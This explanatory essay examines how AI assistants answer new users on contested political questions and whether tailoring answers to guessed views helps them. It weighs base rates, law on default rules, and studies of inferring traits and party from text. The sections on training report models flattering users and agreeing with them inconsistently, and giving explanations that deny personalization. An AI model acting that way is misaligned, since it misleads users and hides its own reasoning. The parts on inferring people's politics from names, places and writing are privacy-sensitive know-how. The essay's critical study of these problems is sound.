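# How AI assistants treat new users: default stances and guesses about a person's politics and values

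## What an assistant can do before it knows the user

Some of the people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are new users the assistant has no record of. This hardly matters when they want a recipe or a line of code, but it does matter when a good answer depends on what the person values. If a new user's first message is "Should abortion be legal?", a question on which thoughtful people disagree, the assistant has to reply before it has learned which side the person is on, or whether they have a side. Computer scientists call this a cold start, the period in which a system must serve a user whose preferences it has not yet observed.

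The assistant can do one of four things. It can give everyone the same answer, most naturally a survey of the main arguments, but possibly a verdict. It can ask whether the user wants to know the law where they live or hear the philosophical arguments, and whether they already have a view. (Learning preferences by asking questions or offering choices is called elicitation.) It can decline to take a position. Or it can guess the person's view from whatever information it has and fit the answer to that guess.

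In practice these approaches overlap. An assistant that declines to answer everyone also has a common default. The term *default stance* covers any position, balance or refusal that an assistant gives on a contested question when it knows nothing about the user. Many replies also set out the arguments and then ask what prompted the question.

All four options have drawbacks. A refusal leaves the user without the arguments they may have come for, and a question takes up their time. Giving everyone the same answer suits some people badly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of lower back pain, where a physical therapist wants anatomical detail that would only get in the way of a patient with no medical background. A guess can misclassify someone by putting them in a group or camp that is not theirs. Whether guessing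 still serves users better on the whole depends partly on the base rate, which is the share of the population that holds a view, without taking into account any cues about the individual.

The problem remains even after the user has a history. Bose and colleagues point out that a cold start recurs whenever a new task depends on preferences that earlier conversations never touched. For example, an assistant that has answered two hundred recipe requests from someone still doesn't know that person's views on abortion.

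### Where the cues come from

Current assistants run on language models, which are programs that continue a given text. A fact about the user can therefore affect the answer only if it reaches that text in some form. Such facts may include the name on the account, a rough location based on the network address, and the language of the interface. Some products also let people write custom instructions that apply to every conversation, or store a memory of earlier ones. Developers decide which of these the model receives, and products differ. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) note in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that many deployed assistants place a user profile or past conversations ahead of the current question. The model may therefore have a description of the person when it answers a question about abortion, even if nothing in that description concerns abortion.

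An assistant always has the user's message to work from. "Should abortion be legal?" reveals little about the user's views, but "Should the state be able to force women to give birth?" and "Should it be legal to kill an unborn child?" each reveal a good deal. The assistant can also see the topic and dialect. Even an *unmarked user*, one whose prompt contains no deliberate signal of identity or opinion, writes in some language and style.

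Some of these cues are much stronger evidence than others. A user who writes "I am pro-life" in a custom instruction has stated a view, so the assistant doesn't need to guess it. A name or a postcode is a *proxy*, an observable cue that stands in for the view or trait one wants to know. An assistant can also use a cue without inferring an opinion. For example, it can use a user's location to describe Irish law rather than Texan law, which makes the answer more relevant without presuming what the user thinks of either.

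### Grundy, and three steps that are easy to confuse

Programs were guessing about new users before the web existed. Elaine Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that suggested novels the way a librarian might. In a later article, *Users are individuals* (1983), she remarked that most programs of the time used a single model of a typical user. Grundy instead built a separate model of each person, quickly and from very little information.

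It did so with about ninety stereotypes, which Rich defined as clusters of characteristics that tend to go together. Each entry had a value (often on a scale from −5 to +5) and a confidence rating from 0 to 1000. The FEMINIST stereotype, for example, listed liberal politics with a rating of 700 and very low piety with a rating of 800. Events that Rich called triggers activated a stereotype. The program also had a default stance, almost half a century before today's assistants. Every new user got the stereotype ANY-PERSON, with middling values on nearly everything and ratings so low that any specific information would override them. It was there partly to keep the program from offending people before it had learned their tastes.

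In the sample dialogue, a man types his name, John Greene. The name "John" activates Grundy's MAN stereotype, which includes a fairly high tolerance for violence, a liking for thrills and a dislike of romance. The program then prompts him for words that describe him, and one he gives is "jewish". Grundy infers that he is politically liberal and, on that basis, suggests *Earth Angels* by Susan Cahill, a novel about a Catholic schoolgirl who nearly becomes a nun. He rejects it. Grundy then checks its reasons for the suggestion one at a time, starting with the least certain. His answers show that he has no interest in the relationship of man to God, so the program corrects that part of his profile. It keeps the guess about his politics, although his only comment on the subject was that the book's politics did not bother him, which many conservatives could also have said.

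Because Grundy stored a justification for everything it inferred, the dialogue separates three steps that people often lump together as "stereotyping". The program inferred a trait (John is a man), inferred a view from a trait (he is Jewish, so he is liberal), and changed its answer because of the inferred view (he is liberal, so suggest this book). Each step can go wrong without the others. John had said he was Jewish, for example, but Grundy wrongly inferred from this that he was interested in religious questions. Unlike the first two steps, which may be unavoidable, the last is optional, since a system can have a fairly good idea of someone's politics and still give them the same answer as everybody else.

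Rich watched 23 people use Grundy. They judged 102 of its 141 suggestions good (72 percent), compared with 54 of 114 books that it picked at random (47 percent). The gap is large, but it overstates how much the stereotypes improved the choice of books. Grundy also used its picture of the user to decide which features of a novel to mention, while the features mentioned for the random books were chosen at random, so better descriptions account for some unknown part of the gain. The guesses beat chance, but no one tested whether they would also beat one sensible list given to all users.

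Grundy could also revise its stereotypes, raising a rating when new evidence confirmed it and lowering it when the evidence conflicted. The MAN stereotype began with high ratings for suspense and fast plots, but these fell considerably after the program had dealt with a series of male intellectuals. Rich noticed, however, that early inferences count for more than later ones, because they shape which questions the program asks next and what it observes. This is a mild form of *self-fulfilling tailoring*, in which tailoring affects the user, or the record of the user, in ways that make the original guess look right.

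The phrase "cold start" spread through research on recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In *Methods and Metrics for Cold-Start Recommendations*, Schein, Popescul and colleagues (2002) used it mainly for the problem of recommending new items, such as films nobody has rated yet, which their method did by looking at the cast. They noted in a footnote that others had already applied the phrase to customers about whom a company knows almost nothing. The new-user problem mirrors the new-item problem, they wrote, if the system has attributes of the user, such as demographic data. Without them, the task is essentially information retrieval, or matching an answer to the request. An assistant faces much the same choice when a new user asks about abortion, since it can use who the person seems to be or answer the question as asked.

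### Why a language model differs

Grundy and the film recommenders picked from a fixed stock of items. A language model composes its answer, so a guess about the user can also affect which argument comes first, how much space each side gets, and whether it says "fetus" or "unborn child". Someone had to enter the link from "jewish" to "liberal" into Grundy, and could have deleted it. A language model can learn associations between groups, tastes and opinions from its training text without anyone programming them in.

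*Implicit personalization* means changing an answer to fit traits the system has inferred about the user, rather than preferences the user has stated. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tests whether three small open models infer such traits. It uses 14,000 scripted conversations in which a simulated user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, some of them stereotypically associated with a group. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, then show which group the model has assigned to the user. All three models inferred a group from stereotyped topics alone, most clearly for gender and race. For some groups, the inference persisted even when it contradicted what the user had said. For example, a model could classify a user as a woman after a question about clothing design, even though he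 had introduced himself as a man. The experiment covered age, gender, race and social class but not political opinion, so it provides little evidence about whether models infer a user's views.

It also shows why the three steps are harder to separate in a language model than in Grundy. A language model has no list of justifications to read. Asking the model is a poor substitute because, according to earlier work that Neplenbroek and colleagues cite, models' explanations of their answers are unfaithful and deny any personalization. The step from trait to view may not even happen separately. Outsiders can, however, directly check the end of the chain with an *audit*, in which they send the system matched requests that differ in one feature, such as a name, and compare the answers.

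### How training can reward agreement

The way developers train assistants is another reason to expect a fitted answer. *Accommodation* is the shift of an answer toward the position that the user holds or presumably holds. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or consistency. One can measure sycophancy on a factual question by comparing the answer with the truth. There is no agreed truth on abortion, so the sign of sycophancy there is inconsistency, such as a model favoring legal abortion with one user and opposing it with the next.

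In the usual account, after a model has learned to produce text, people compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters even slightly prefer answers that side with the person asking, the reward model learns that preference and training passes it on to the language model.

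Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more agreeable than it was before. Take a question on which a share *p* of the original model's answers agree with the user. In their idealized version of the training, that share changes by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ its average over the rest, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes; $Z$ is the average over all answers. The sign of the change depends only on whether $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, but its size depends heavily on $p$. With $m_1 = 1.5$ and $m_0 = 1$, a model that agreed half the time moves to 60 percent, while one that agreed 2 percent of the time moves to about 3 percent. So training shifts the model most where it had no settled answer to begin with,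 as is likely on a contested moral question. (Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy as agreement with false beliefs, but the formula holds for any yes-or-no property of an answer.) In their account, the bias favors whoever is asking, so the same reward model can pull toward opposite answers for users on opposite sides. The user need not have declared a side, because Shapira and colleagues also count a stance that the question only implies, as in "why do all these so-called experts lie about climate change?"

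*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) gave the first broad evidence of how strongly raters favor agreement. It analyzed 15,000 comparisons that crowdworkers had made for Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Shapira and colleagues tested reward models directly, on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken suggestion. On average, corrections scored higher than agreeing answers for most prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher for roughly 30 to 40 percent of them.

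Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the simple story is overstated. In three collections of human preferences, the winning answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in the Anthropic data, 8.6 in votes from a public site where people compare models, and only 1.5 in a collection that drew annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. Much of this lean came from cases where agreeing was appropriate because the user was right. That is a fair correction, but the lean was larger in all three collections on contested moral and interpersonal claims, such as those about abortion, at 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points. The differences between the collections also suggest that the lean depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and how.

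Companies can also encourage sycophancy through other training choices. OpenAI's April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that its changes to the model had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that such clicks can favor agreeable answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). Automated judges, which increasingly replace human raters, can also favor agreeable answers. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write a grading guide for "supportiveness", the guide rewarded answers that validate the user's views. A small model trained on that guide gave in to unwarranted claims about six percentage points more often than one trained on the opposite guide.

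They produced their largest effect without further training, by placing a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user directly before a message written to suit that user. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. It rose in all 14, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else had little effect. The personas were synthetic and the messages were designed to invite agreement, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens to real users. OpenAI reported that stored memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

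## When a guess serves users better than a common default

Training may push an assistant toward answers that fit the user, but that does not settle whether users are better off with them. The condition for that is a short piece of arithmetic. Give the common default a score of 0. An answer tailored to a guess about the user scores $g$ if the guess is right and $-l$ if it is wrong. If the guess is right with probability $p$, tailoring scores on average

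$$pg-(1-p)l$$

which is above zero only when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant only needs to be right more than half the time. If it does twice as much harm, the threshold is 67 percent; at three times it is 75 percent, and at nine times 90 percent. Equivalently, the odds that the guess is right must exceed $l/g$, the ratio of the harm from a wrong guess to the good from a right one. Odds are easier to work with when there are several cues.

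On political questions, there is some reason to think that $l$, the loss from a wrong guess, is larger than the gain from a correct one. A survey of the arguments already gives users most of what they need, so a correct guess mainly saves them some reading. A wrong guess can leave out the arguments they came for, and it may also show them what politics the assistant assumed they had. This is a judgment, and it would be different for someone who finds surveys useless.

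### An invented district

In an invented example, 600 of a district's 1,000 voters support Party A. A new user from the district asks which party would do more for local businesses. The assistant can compare the parties, which is the common default, or write its answer for a supporter of A. Suppose that, relative to the default, a right guess helps the user by an amount *g* and a wrong guess harms the user by 3*g*. If the assistant guesses from the base rate alone, it is right 60 percent of the time, and tailoring leaves users worse off by an average of 0.6*g* each.

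Now suppose the assistant also knows that the user has a rural postcode, as 30 percent of A's supporters and 20 percent of the other voters do. The likelihood ratio of a cue is its frequency among people who have a trait divided by its frequency among people who lack it, which is 1.5 here. Of the 260 voters with a rural postcode, 180 support A, which is 69 percent. (In odds, the prior of 1.5 to 1 multiplied by the likelihood ratio of 1.5 is 2.25 to 1.) The guess is now more than twice as likely to be right as wrong, but it is still below the threshold of 75 percent, so tailoring loses 0.23*g*. If a wrong guess did only twice as much harm as a right one does good, tailoring would be better than the default.

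Then the user mentions that their house has well water, which is also true of 30 percent of A's supporters and 20 percent of the other voters. Multiplying by 1.5 again gives odds of 3.375 to 1, or 77 percent. That clears the threshold, so tailoring seems to gain 0.09*g*. But the multiplication is valid only if, within each group of voters, people with a rural postcode are no more likely than the rest to have a well. If every rural house has a well and every house in town has mains water, the same 260 people show both cues and 180 of them support A, so the probability is still 69 percent. An assistant that counted the same evidence twice would expect a small gain but cause a loss of 0.23*g*.

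Most real cues fall between these extremes. To raise the guess from 69 to 75 percent, the second cue would need a likelihood ratio of at least 1.33 among people who already show the first. Place, dialect, hobbies and topics of conversation tend to go together, so an assistant that has noticed six of them may have much less evidence than six independent cues would provide, and its confidence can rise much faster than its accuracy.

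The guess also gets weaker when the question is about an issue. Suppose the user asks whether the fuel tax should go up, and that 65 percent of A's supporters and 35 percent of other voters oppose an increase. For a user with a rural postcode, the chance of opposing it is

$$0.69\times0.65+0.31\times0.35\approx0.56$$

The postcode allows a fairly good guess about the person's party, but using that party to guess their view gives a poor result. The guess about their view has a 56 percent chance of being right, compared with 53 percent without any cue.

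| What the assistant knows | Chance that the user supports A | Average score if it tailors to party | Chance that the user opposes the tax | Average score if it tailors to that view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 60% | −0.60*g* | 53% | −0.88*g* |
| One cue | 69% | −0.23*g* | 56% | −0.77*g* |
| Two independent cues | 77% | +0.09*g* | 58% | −0.67*g* |
| The user says they support A | 100% | +1.00*g* | 65% | −0.40*g* |

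As the last row shows, even if the user has stated their party, a guess about their view of the fuel tax is right only 65 percent of the time. With these numbers, no amount of evidence about party could justify tailoring the answer on the tax.

The calculation assumes that a postcode helps predict someone's view of the tax only by indicating their party, which is unlikely because rural people tend to drive further. If 80 percent of A's rural supporters and 60 percent of other rural voters opposed the increase, a guess based on a rural postcode would be right 74 percent of the time, just short of the threshold. But an assistant would need data on what rural people in the district think of the tax to know this, and with that data it would not need to guess their party.

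### The ecological fallacy

The easiest data to find for estimating figures like 65 and 35 percent are about places, such as election results by district, census tables and regional polls. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) showed how badly such data can mislead about people. It distinguished individual correlations, which compare persons, from ecological correlations, which compare groups such as state populations. In US census data, states with a larger share of foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy rates, with a correlation of −0.53. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was positive, at 0.12. The two correlations had opposite signs because immigrants, though somewhat more likely to be illiterate, tended to settle in states where the native-born population was unusually literate.

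The ecological fallacy, named in 1958, is the mistake of reading a correlation between groups as a correlation between individuals. In the invented district, suppose we know only that 60 percent of voters support A and 53 percent oppose the fuel tax. If every voter outside A opposed the tax, only 22 percent of A's supporters would. If no voter outside A opposed it, 88 percent of A's supporters would. Any share in between also fits the totals, so they don't show whether A's supporters are more or less likely than other voters to oppose the tax. Adding other districts does not fix this, because opposition might be highest where A is strongest due to strong feelings about the tax among the minority who vote against A there.

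A figure about a place can support a guess about someone who lives there. If 60 percent of a district's voters support A, a randomly chosen voter there has a 60 percent chance of supporting A. But it is a mistake to treat the fact that rural districts favor A as evidence that rural people within a mixed district do too. Much political writing describes how places vote, and a language model that learned from it could plausibly pick up associations of this kind and apply them to individual users.

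### Defaults in law and policy

Before people put political questions to chatbots, legal scholars were asking what should happen to someone who has not made a choice, such as an employee who never returns the pension form. Cass Sunstein (2012), in *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules*, compared three approaches. An impersonal default gives everyone the same setting unless they opt out. Active choosing makes everyone decide for themselves. A personalized default gives each person the setting that fits their own past choices, or those of similar people, and also lets them opt out. An assistant does much the same things when it gives a common answer, asks a question or guesses.

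Sunstein weighs the burden of making decisions against the harm from errors. He favors impersonal defaults when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and they do not differ in ways that matter. He favors active choosing when people do differ, are familiar with the subject and want to choose, especially if whoever sets the default knows little about them. An accurate personalized default can lead to as few errors as active choosing without taking up people's time. In pensions, for example, Sunstein cites evidence that defaults adjusted for differences such as age can raise the probability of enrolling in the default plan by 60 percent. He adds the conditions that whoever sets the defaults is trustworthy and that people can opt out. He also concedes that people learn more from choosing for themselves.

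The formula can also include the burden of answering a question. Suppose a question takes $c$ in the user's time and trouble, and an honest reply gets them the correctly tailored answer. Asking is then better than guessing whenever $c<(1-p)(g+l)$. In the invented district, with two independent cues and a guess that is 77 percent accurate, asking is better unless $c$ exceeds $0.91g$, nearly the whole benefit of a good answer. With a guess that is 95 percent accurate, asking is better only if $c$ is below $0.2g$. A short question is therefore usually better until guesses become very accurate. But in *Deciding by Default* (2013), a later version of the essay, Sunstein warned that people would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to choose everything, so an assistant can't ask about everything either.

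He also rejected the idea that a default should simply follow the majority. If 55 percent of people slightly prefer one rule and 45 percent strongly prefer another, the second is probably the better default. The same reasoning puts the threshold above 50 percent when $l$ is larger than $g$.

Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, argued for personalized defaults. Their main example is a person who dies without a will. In the studies they cite, 55 percent of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34 percent of married mothers, and they questioned why the law should divide both kinds of estate in the same way. They called a rule that depends on one trait, such as sex, a crude default, and preferred granular defaults that combine many traits with a person's past behavior. Sex alone is a weak cue, since even among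 fathers, 45 percent did not leave everything to their spouse.

One proposal for finding out what people really want is to pay a million Americans to act as "guinea pigs". They would get plenty of information and time to choose among contract terms, and everyone else would get the terms picked by the guinea pigs most like them. This is more careful than most guessing because it starts from the informed choices of individuals and so avoids the ecological fallacy. People could also see and change their own profiles.

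Porat and Strahilevitz answered the objection that this is stereotyping by arguing that every default is statistical. Even a rule that ignores sex is a guess based on the average of the whole population. This seems right for inheritance, because the estate has to go to somebody, and it also applies to an assistant that gives every user the same verdict. An assistant that told everyone in the invented district to vote for A would be relying on the base rate, and it would be wrong for 40 percent of them. But an assistant can also set out both parties' cases, an option with no close equivalent in the law of wills. Deciding what to include still takes judgment, but the answer does not depend on which party the reader supports.

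### From pensions to political answers

In pensions, wills and contracts, what makes a default right for someone is usually fairly clear. An employee wants enough to retire on, and the law of wills is meant to carry out what the dead person would have wanted. If the guess is right, the person gains, and $g$ is positive almost by definition.

A political answer is different because knowing what someone thinks does not tell you which answer would be good for them. A user who opposes the fuel tax may be asking because they want to hear the best case for it. Another may be perfectly happy with an answer that confirms their view and still come away knowing less than they would have from the default. In such cases a correct guess gains nothing or does harm. If $g$ is negative, however slightly, the threshold rises above 100 percent, and the assistant could know the user's politics perfectly without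 having a reason to tailor. Better data would help with the guinea pigs' problem but not with this one. (Whether a correct guess can wrong someone even when the answer does them no harm is a separate, moral question.)

Sunstein's examples of bad defaults include an imagined election in which anyone who does nothing counts as voting for the incumbent, and an imagined country that enrolls people in a political party unless they opt out. Both defaults are impersonal. If the country instead enrolled each citizen in the party that data predicted they would choose, it would make far fewer errors, but most people would probably find it at least as objectionable. An assistant's reply has much less force than a party registration, so the comparison shows only that fitting a political default to the person can fail to remove the problem with it.

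Porat and Strahilevitz set aside a group of cases where personalization works badly, which they called fundamental values default rules. Their example was a landlord's duty to keep a rented home fit to live in. A tenant's record of choosing cheap things might predict that they would give up this protection for lower rent. Society may still want to require them to give it up explicitly, because it would rather some people pay for protection they don't want than others lose protection they badly need. In the formula, this is a large $l$. They concluded that personalized defaults work best where the law is most willing to defer to the preferences of the people affected. Being able to hear the other side of a political question seems more like the protection of a habitable home than like a default delivery address, although people who think that adults should get whatever news they like will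 disagree.

Their proposal for personalized disclosure is closer to what an assistant does, because it concerns which information people see. They noted that devout Mormons get warnings about mixing a medicine with alcohol, and single men living alone get warnings about pregnancy. Long lists bury the one warning that matters to a given reader. They would leave out the irrelevant warnings, and they thought it acceptable to vary the content of a government message with the audience's personality so long as all of it was true. This seems sensible for drug labels. On the fuel tax, though, an assistant could tell rural users only about longer drives and town users only about cleaner air, and both groups would understand the dispute less well even though every sentence was accurate. Unlike a pregnancy warning for a man living alone, an argument for the other side is relevant to a voter even if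 it doesn't appeal to them.

Opting out is also harder. An employee can look up their pension contribution and change it, but a user who gets an answer written for a supporter of A may not know there was another version. Sunstein wrote that automatic enrollment can be a form of manipulation if people do not know they are enrolled. He also found that people often read a default as a recommendation from someone sensible, which would make an unannounced guess more persuasive than an announced one. His condition about trust is also a problem, because a developer that trains on users' approval has an interest in agreeable answers, while a pension fund has no similar interest in any particular contribution rate.

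Political opinions also affect other people through votes, and Sunstein would prefer a default that avoids significant harm to third parties. Neighbors who get different accounts of the same tax may find it harder to settle the matter. Neither $g$ nor $l$ includes this harm, because both cover only the user.

New Rambler Review's *Affording Choice* criticized Sunstein for being too cautious about personalized defaults in areas where people benefit from variety. It suggested building a "diversity quotient" into them, which might keep the benefits of tailoring while correcting for its narrowness. This would work well enough for consumer products such as breakfast cereal. For a political answer, it would mean adding arguments from the other side until the user had a fair idea of both, which would more or less recreate the common default.

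The legal argument does apply to cues about a person's circumstances. If someone asks what the fuel tax would cost them, the assistant can use the same postcode as before to guess that they drive long distances, without guessing what they think of the tax. An answer based on that guess will usually help a rural user, and the assistant can state the assumption so that a user who works from home can correct it. Here $g$ is plainly positive and $l$ is small, so even a guess with a 69 percent chance of being right is enough.

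### Measuring the gain and sharing the loss

The formula doesn't specify how to measure $g$ and $l$. People could rate tailored and common answers, but raters tend to favor agreeable answers, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this tendency is stronger on contested moral claims. Such ratings would therefore tend to make $g$ look large. Testing what users understood about the tax a week later might give a much smaller figure, or a negative one. Choosing between these measures requires a judgment, which arithmetic can't provide, about whether an assistant should please people or inform them. Sunstein (2017), in *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)*, argued that the choice between defaults and active choosing depends on a form of cost-benefit analysis, which is reasonable provided there is some agreement on what counts as a benefit.

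Even when the numbers are agreed, an average can hide who is harmed. In the most favorable case for the invented district, the two cues are independent and tailoring to party gains 0.09*g* per user. Seventy voters show both cues. Of these, 54 support A and gain *g* each, while the other 16 lose 3*g* each, for a total gain of 6*g*. The 16 are people whose homes and habits do not match their politics, and the assistant will misjudge them again whenever a similar question comes up. Some of them may also be less likely to object. Sunstein describes a British savings plan with an unusually high default contribution of 12 percent of pay. Most employees opted out within a year, but those on lower incomes were more likely to stay. He suggested that they might have had more to worry about or less confidence in their own judgment. If assistants' users behave the same way, those least able to cope with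 a bad default will be more likely to keep it.

Machine-learning researchers have found similar patterns in ordinary prediction. *When Personalization Harms* (2022) gives a stylized example in which a model that ignores sex and age makes 50 errors. A second model that uses them makes only 24, but all 24 are about young women, for whom the first model made none. The second model was of too simple a type to fit the real pattern, so a more flexible one might have avoided the harm. A more flexible model would not help in the invented district, because the assistant cannot tell the 16 voters from the 54.

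*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) uses a measure that would detect the harm to the young women. For each group, it subtracts the personalized model's average cost from the generic model's, and a negative result means that personalization harms the group. But each group consists of people who share the attributes that the model uses. In the invented district, the 70 voters with a rural postcode and a well form one group, and because they gain 0.09*g* on average, the measure detects no harm. Within that group, each of A's supporters gains *g* and everyone else loses 3*g*.

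## How accurately a person's politics can be guessed

The link between personal traits and politics is easiest to measure for demographic traits, because surveys have recorded them alongside people's votes for decades. In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) used the American National Election Studies, a series of academic surveys, to test how well age, gender, race, education and income together predict a person's vote. For each presidential election from 1952 to 2020, they fitted a model to 80 percent of the respondents and used it to predict the votes of the rest. On average, 63.9 percent of the predictions were correct, compared with 63.4 percent for predictions of party.

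These figures cover only people who voted for or identified with one of the two main parties, so a coin toss would be right about half the time. In a lopsided election, always guessing the winner does better than that. Richard Nixon won about 62 percent of the two-party vote in 1972, so guessing "Nixon" for every voter would have been nearly as accurate as the average model. When Kim and Zilinsky added independents as a third group, accuracy in guessing party fell to 56.2 percent.

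Knowing more about people's circumstances improves the guesses a little. The models correctly predicted 67.4 percent of votes and 67.2 percent of party affiliations when given religion, church attendance, region, marital status, home ownership and a few other facts. Both figures are just above the 67 percent accuracy an assistant would need for guessing to do more good than harm, if a wrong guess did twice as much harm as a right one did good.

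A gap between demographic groups can matter a great deal in an election and still be nearly useless for guessing one person's politics. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another vote Republican, and the groups are the same size, guessing by group is right 60 percent of the time. Kim and Zilinsky also found no significant rise in accuracy over the period, even though the parties had moved apart. A measure of how well the models rank voters from most Democratic to most Republican did improve, by about 0.02 per decade on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2020, their best demographic model still got 34 percent of voters wrong.

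A user's stated party is a much stronger cue to how they vote than their age, sex, race, education and income combined. Since 1996, models that used party along with those five traits have generally predicted at least 90 percent of votes correctly.

### Names and addresses

An assistant may have a new user's name and rough location. American campaigns have long used similar cues. They buy voter files, which combine state voting records with commercial data and often include a guess at each person's party. Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018) tested five of these files. It looked up members of a survey panel by name and address and compared each file's guess with the party the person had reported. The two best files were right for 76 and 73 percent of the panel members they contained, and the worst for 59 percent.

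Errors were more common for Republicans. The file that was 76 percent accurate overall correctly identified 85 percent of Democrats but only 70 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center attributed this partly to Black Americans, a large majority of whom are Democrats or lean Democratic. An overall accuracy figure therefore combines people whose party is fairly easy to guess with people for whom the guess is little better than chance.

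These results depend on more than the name and address, which mostly serve to find the right record. According to TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data*, a vendor's guide to its own file, the company trained its party model on more than 56,000 survey respondents and uses people's voting history, consumer interests and, where available, party registration. A Capitol Weekly reply to the Pew study pointed out that where a state publishes no party registration data, a model has to rely partly on how a person's precinct voted, which is the same for everybody on the street.

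An assistant that sees "Maria" and "Phoenix" has far less information. It might use a surname to guess ethnicity and then ethnicity to guess party, but the guess about ethnicity is also often wrong. Even with addresses and commercial data, the voter files correctly identified only 64 to 75 percent of Hispanic panelists. Two of the files correctly identified about three-quarters of Black panelists, and another only 56 percent.

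### Traits from text

Language models can infer personal traits from what people write. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments from 520 Reddit profiles, asking for eight facts about each writer, such as age, sex, location and income. GPT-4, then the best model, was right 85.5 percent of the time. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent). It inferred that one commuter lived in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a maneuver drivers make there.

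These figures overstate the models' accuracy. Staab and colleagues had no independent record of who the writers were, so they labeled the profiles themselves. They scored the models only on facts of which they were at least "quite certain", so people whose comments revealed nothing did not lower the scores. In a harder test, a chatbot tried to work out the location, age and sex of simulated users told not to reveal them, and it was right 59.2 percent of the time.

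None of the eight facts was political. A system could guess someone's traits from their writing and then infer their politics from those traits, but Kim and Zilinsky's results indicate that this method can't be very accurate. Their models used people's own answers about their age, sex, race, education and income and still got more than a third of votes wrong. To do much better, a system has to pick up direct signs of a person's politics.

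### Politics from text

In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can guess a person's politics from what they write online. They used writing by two groups of Americans. The first was 3,511 people who had given their party on their profiles on Debate.org, a site where people argued in pairs for and against a proposition. The second came from Reddit, where the researchers had to infer each person's party. They sampled 1,000 people whose comments had been well received in a conservative forum and another 1,000 from a Democratic one, then collected up to 100 of each person's recent comments from outside those two forums. After some filtering, 1,992 people remained.

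Two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then classified each writer as closer to the Republicans or the Democrats. Both date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

The results are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of accuracy. Suppose a program looks at 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats and labels 60 of them Republican, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of its "Republican" labels that are right, is 40 out of 60, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the actual Republicans that it finds, is 40 out of 50, or 0.80. The F1 score is

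$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

which comes to 0.73. The same calculation for the Democrats gives 0.67, and the average of the two, known as the macro F1, is 0.70. The program was also right about 70 of the 100 people. With groups of equal size, the macro F1 is usually close to plain accuracy, but it penalizes lopsided guessing. A program that labeled everybody a Democrat would be right half the time and would score only 0.33. Random guessing scores about 0.5.

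From a single text, GPT-4o scored 0.647 on Debate.org and 0.624 on Reddit, while Llama scored 0.619 and 0.534. These figures include texts about politics. GPT-4o did slightly worse on single non-political texts and a good deal better when Lee and colleagues pooled everything a person had written:

| GPT-4o's macro F1 | One text, any topic | One non-political text | All of a person's non-political texts | All of a person's political texts |
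|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate.org | 0.647 | 0.619 | 0.685 | 0.750 |
| Reddit | 0.624 | 0.606 | 0.799 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, a "text" is everything the person wrote in one forum, so even the single-text scores there can draw on several comments.

Older methods come close to GPT-4o on single non-political texts. A conventional classifier that Lee and colleagues trained on Debate.org arguments scored 0.612, not significantly different from GPT-4o's 0.619. But GPT-4o needed no training examples, so anyone who can write a prompt can now make guesses that used to require a labeled dataset and someone who knew how to use it.

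### Why some texts give people away

Accuracy depends heavily on the subject being discussed. On Debate.org, GPT-4o could guess people's party from their arguments about religion (0.742) almost as well as from those about politics. It also did fairly well with science (0.698) and health (0.687), but less well with sports, music, fashion and movies. Scores tended to be higher for subjects whose language resembled that of political discussion and for those that attracted the same users.

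GPT-4o's confidence also depended on particular words. It was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla in a discussion of cars, or Taylor Swift in one about music, than about texts with words like "car" or "foods". Texts containing "abortion" or "minimum wage" were among those it was most confident about, presumably because of what people said about these subjects, since Democrats and Republicans on Debate.org used each term about equally often.

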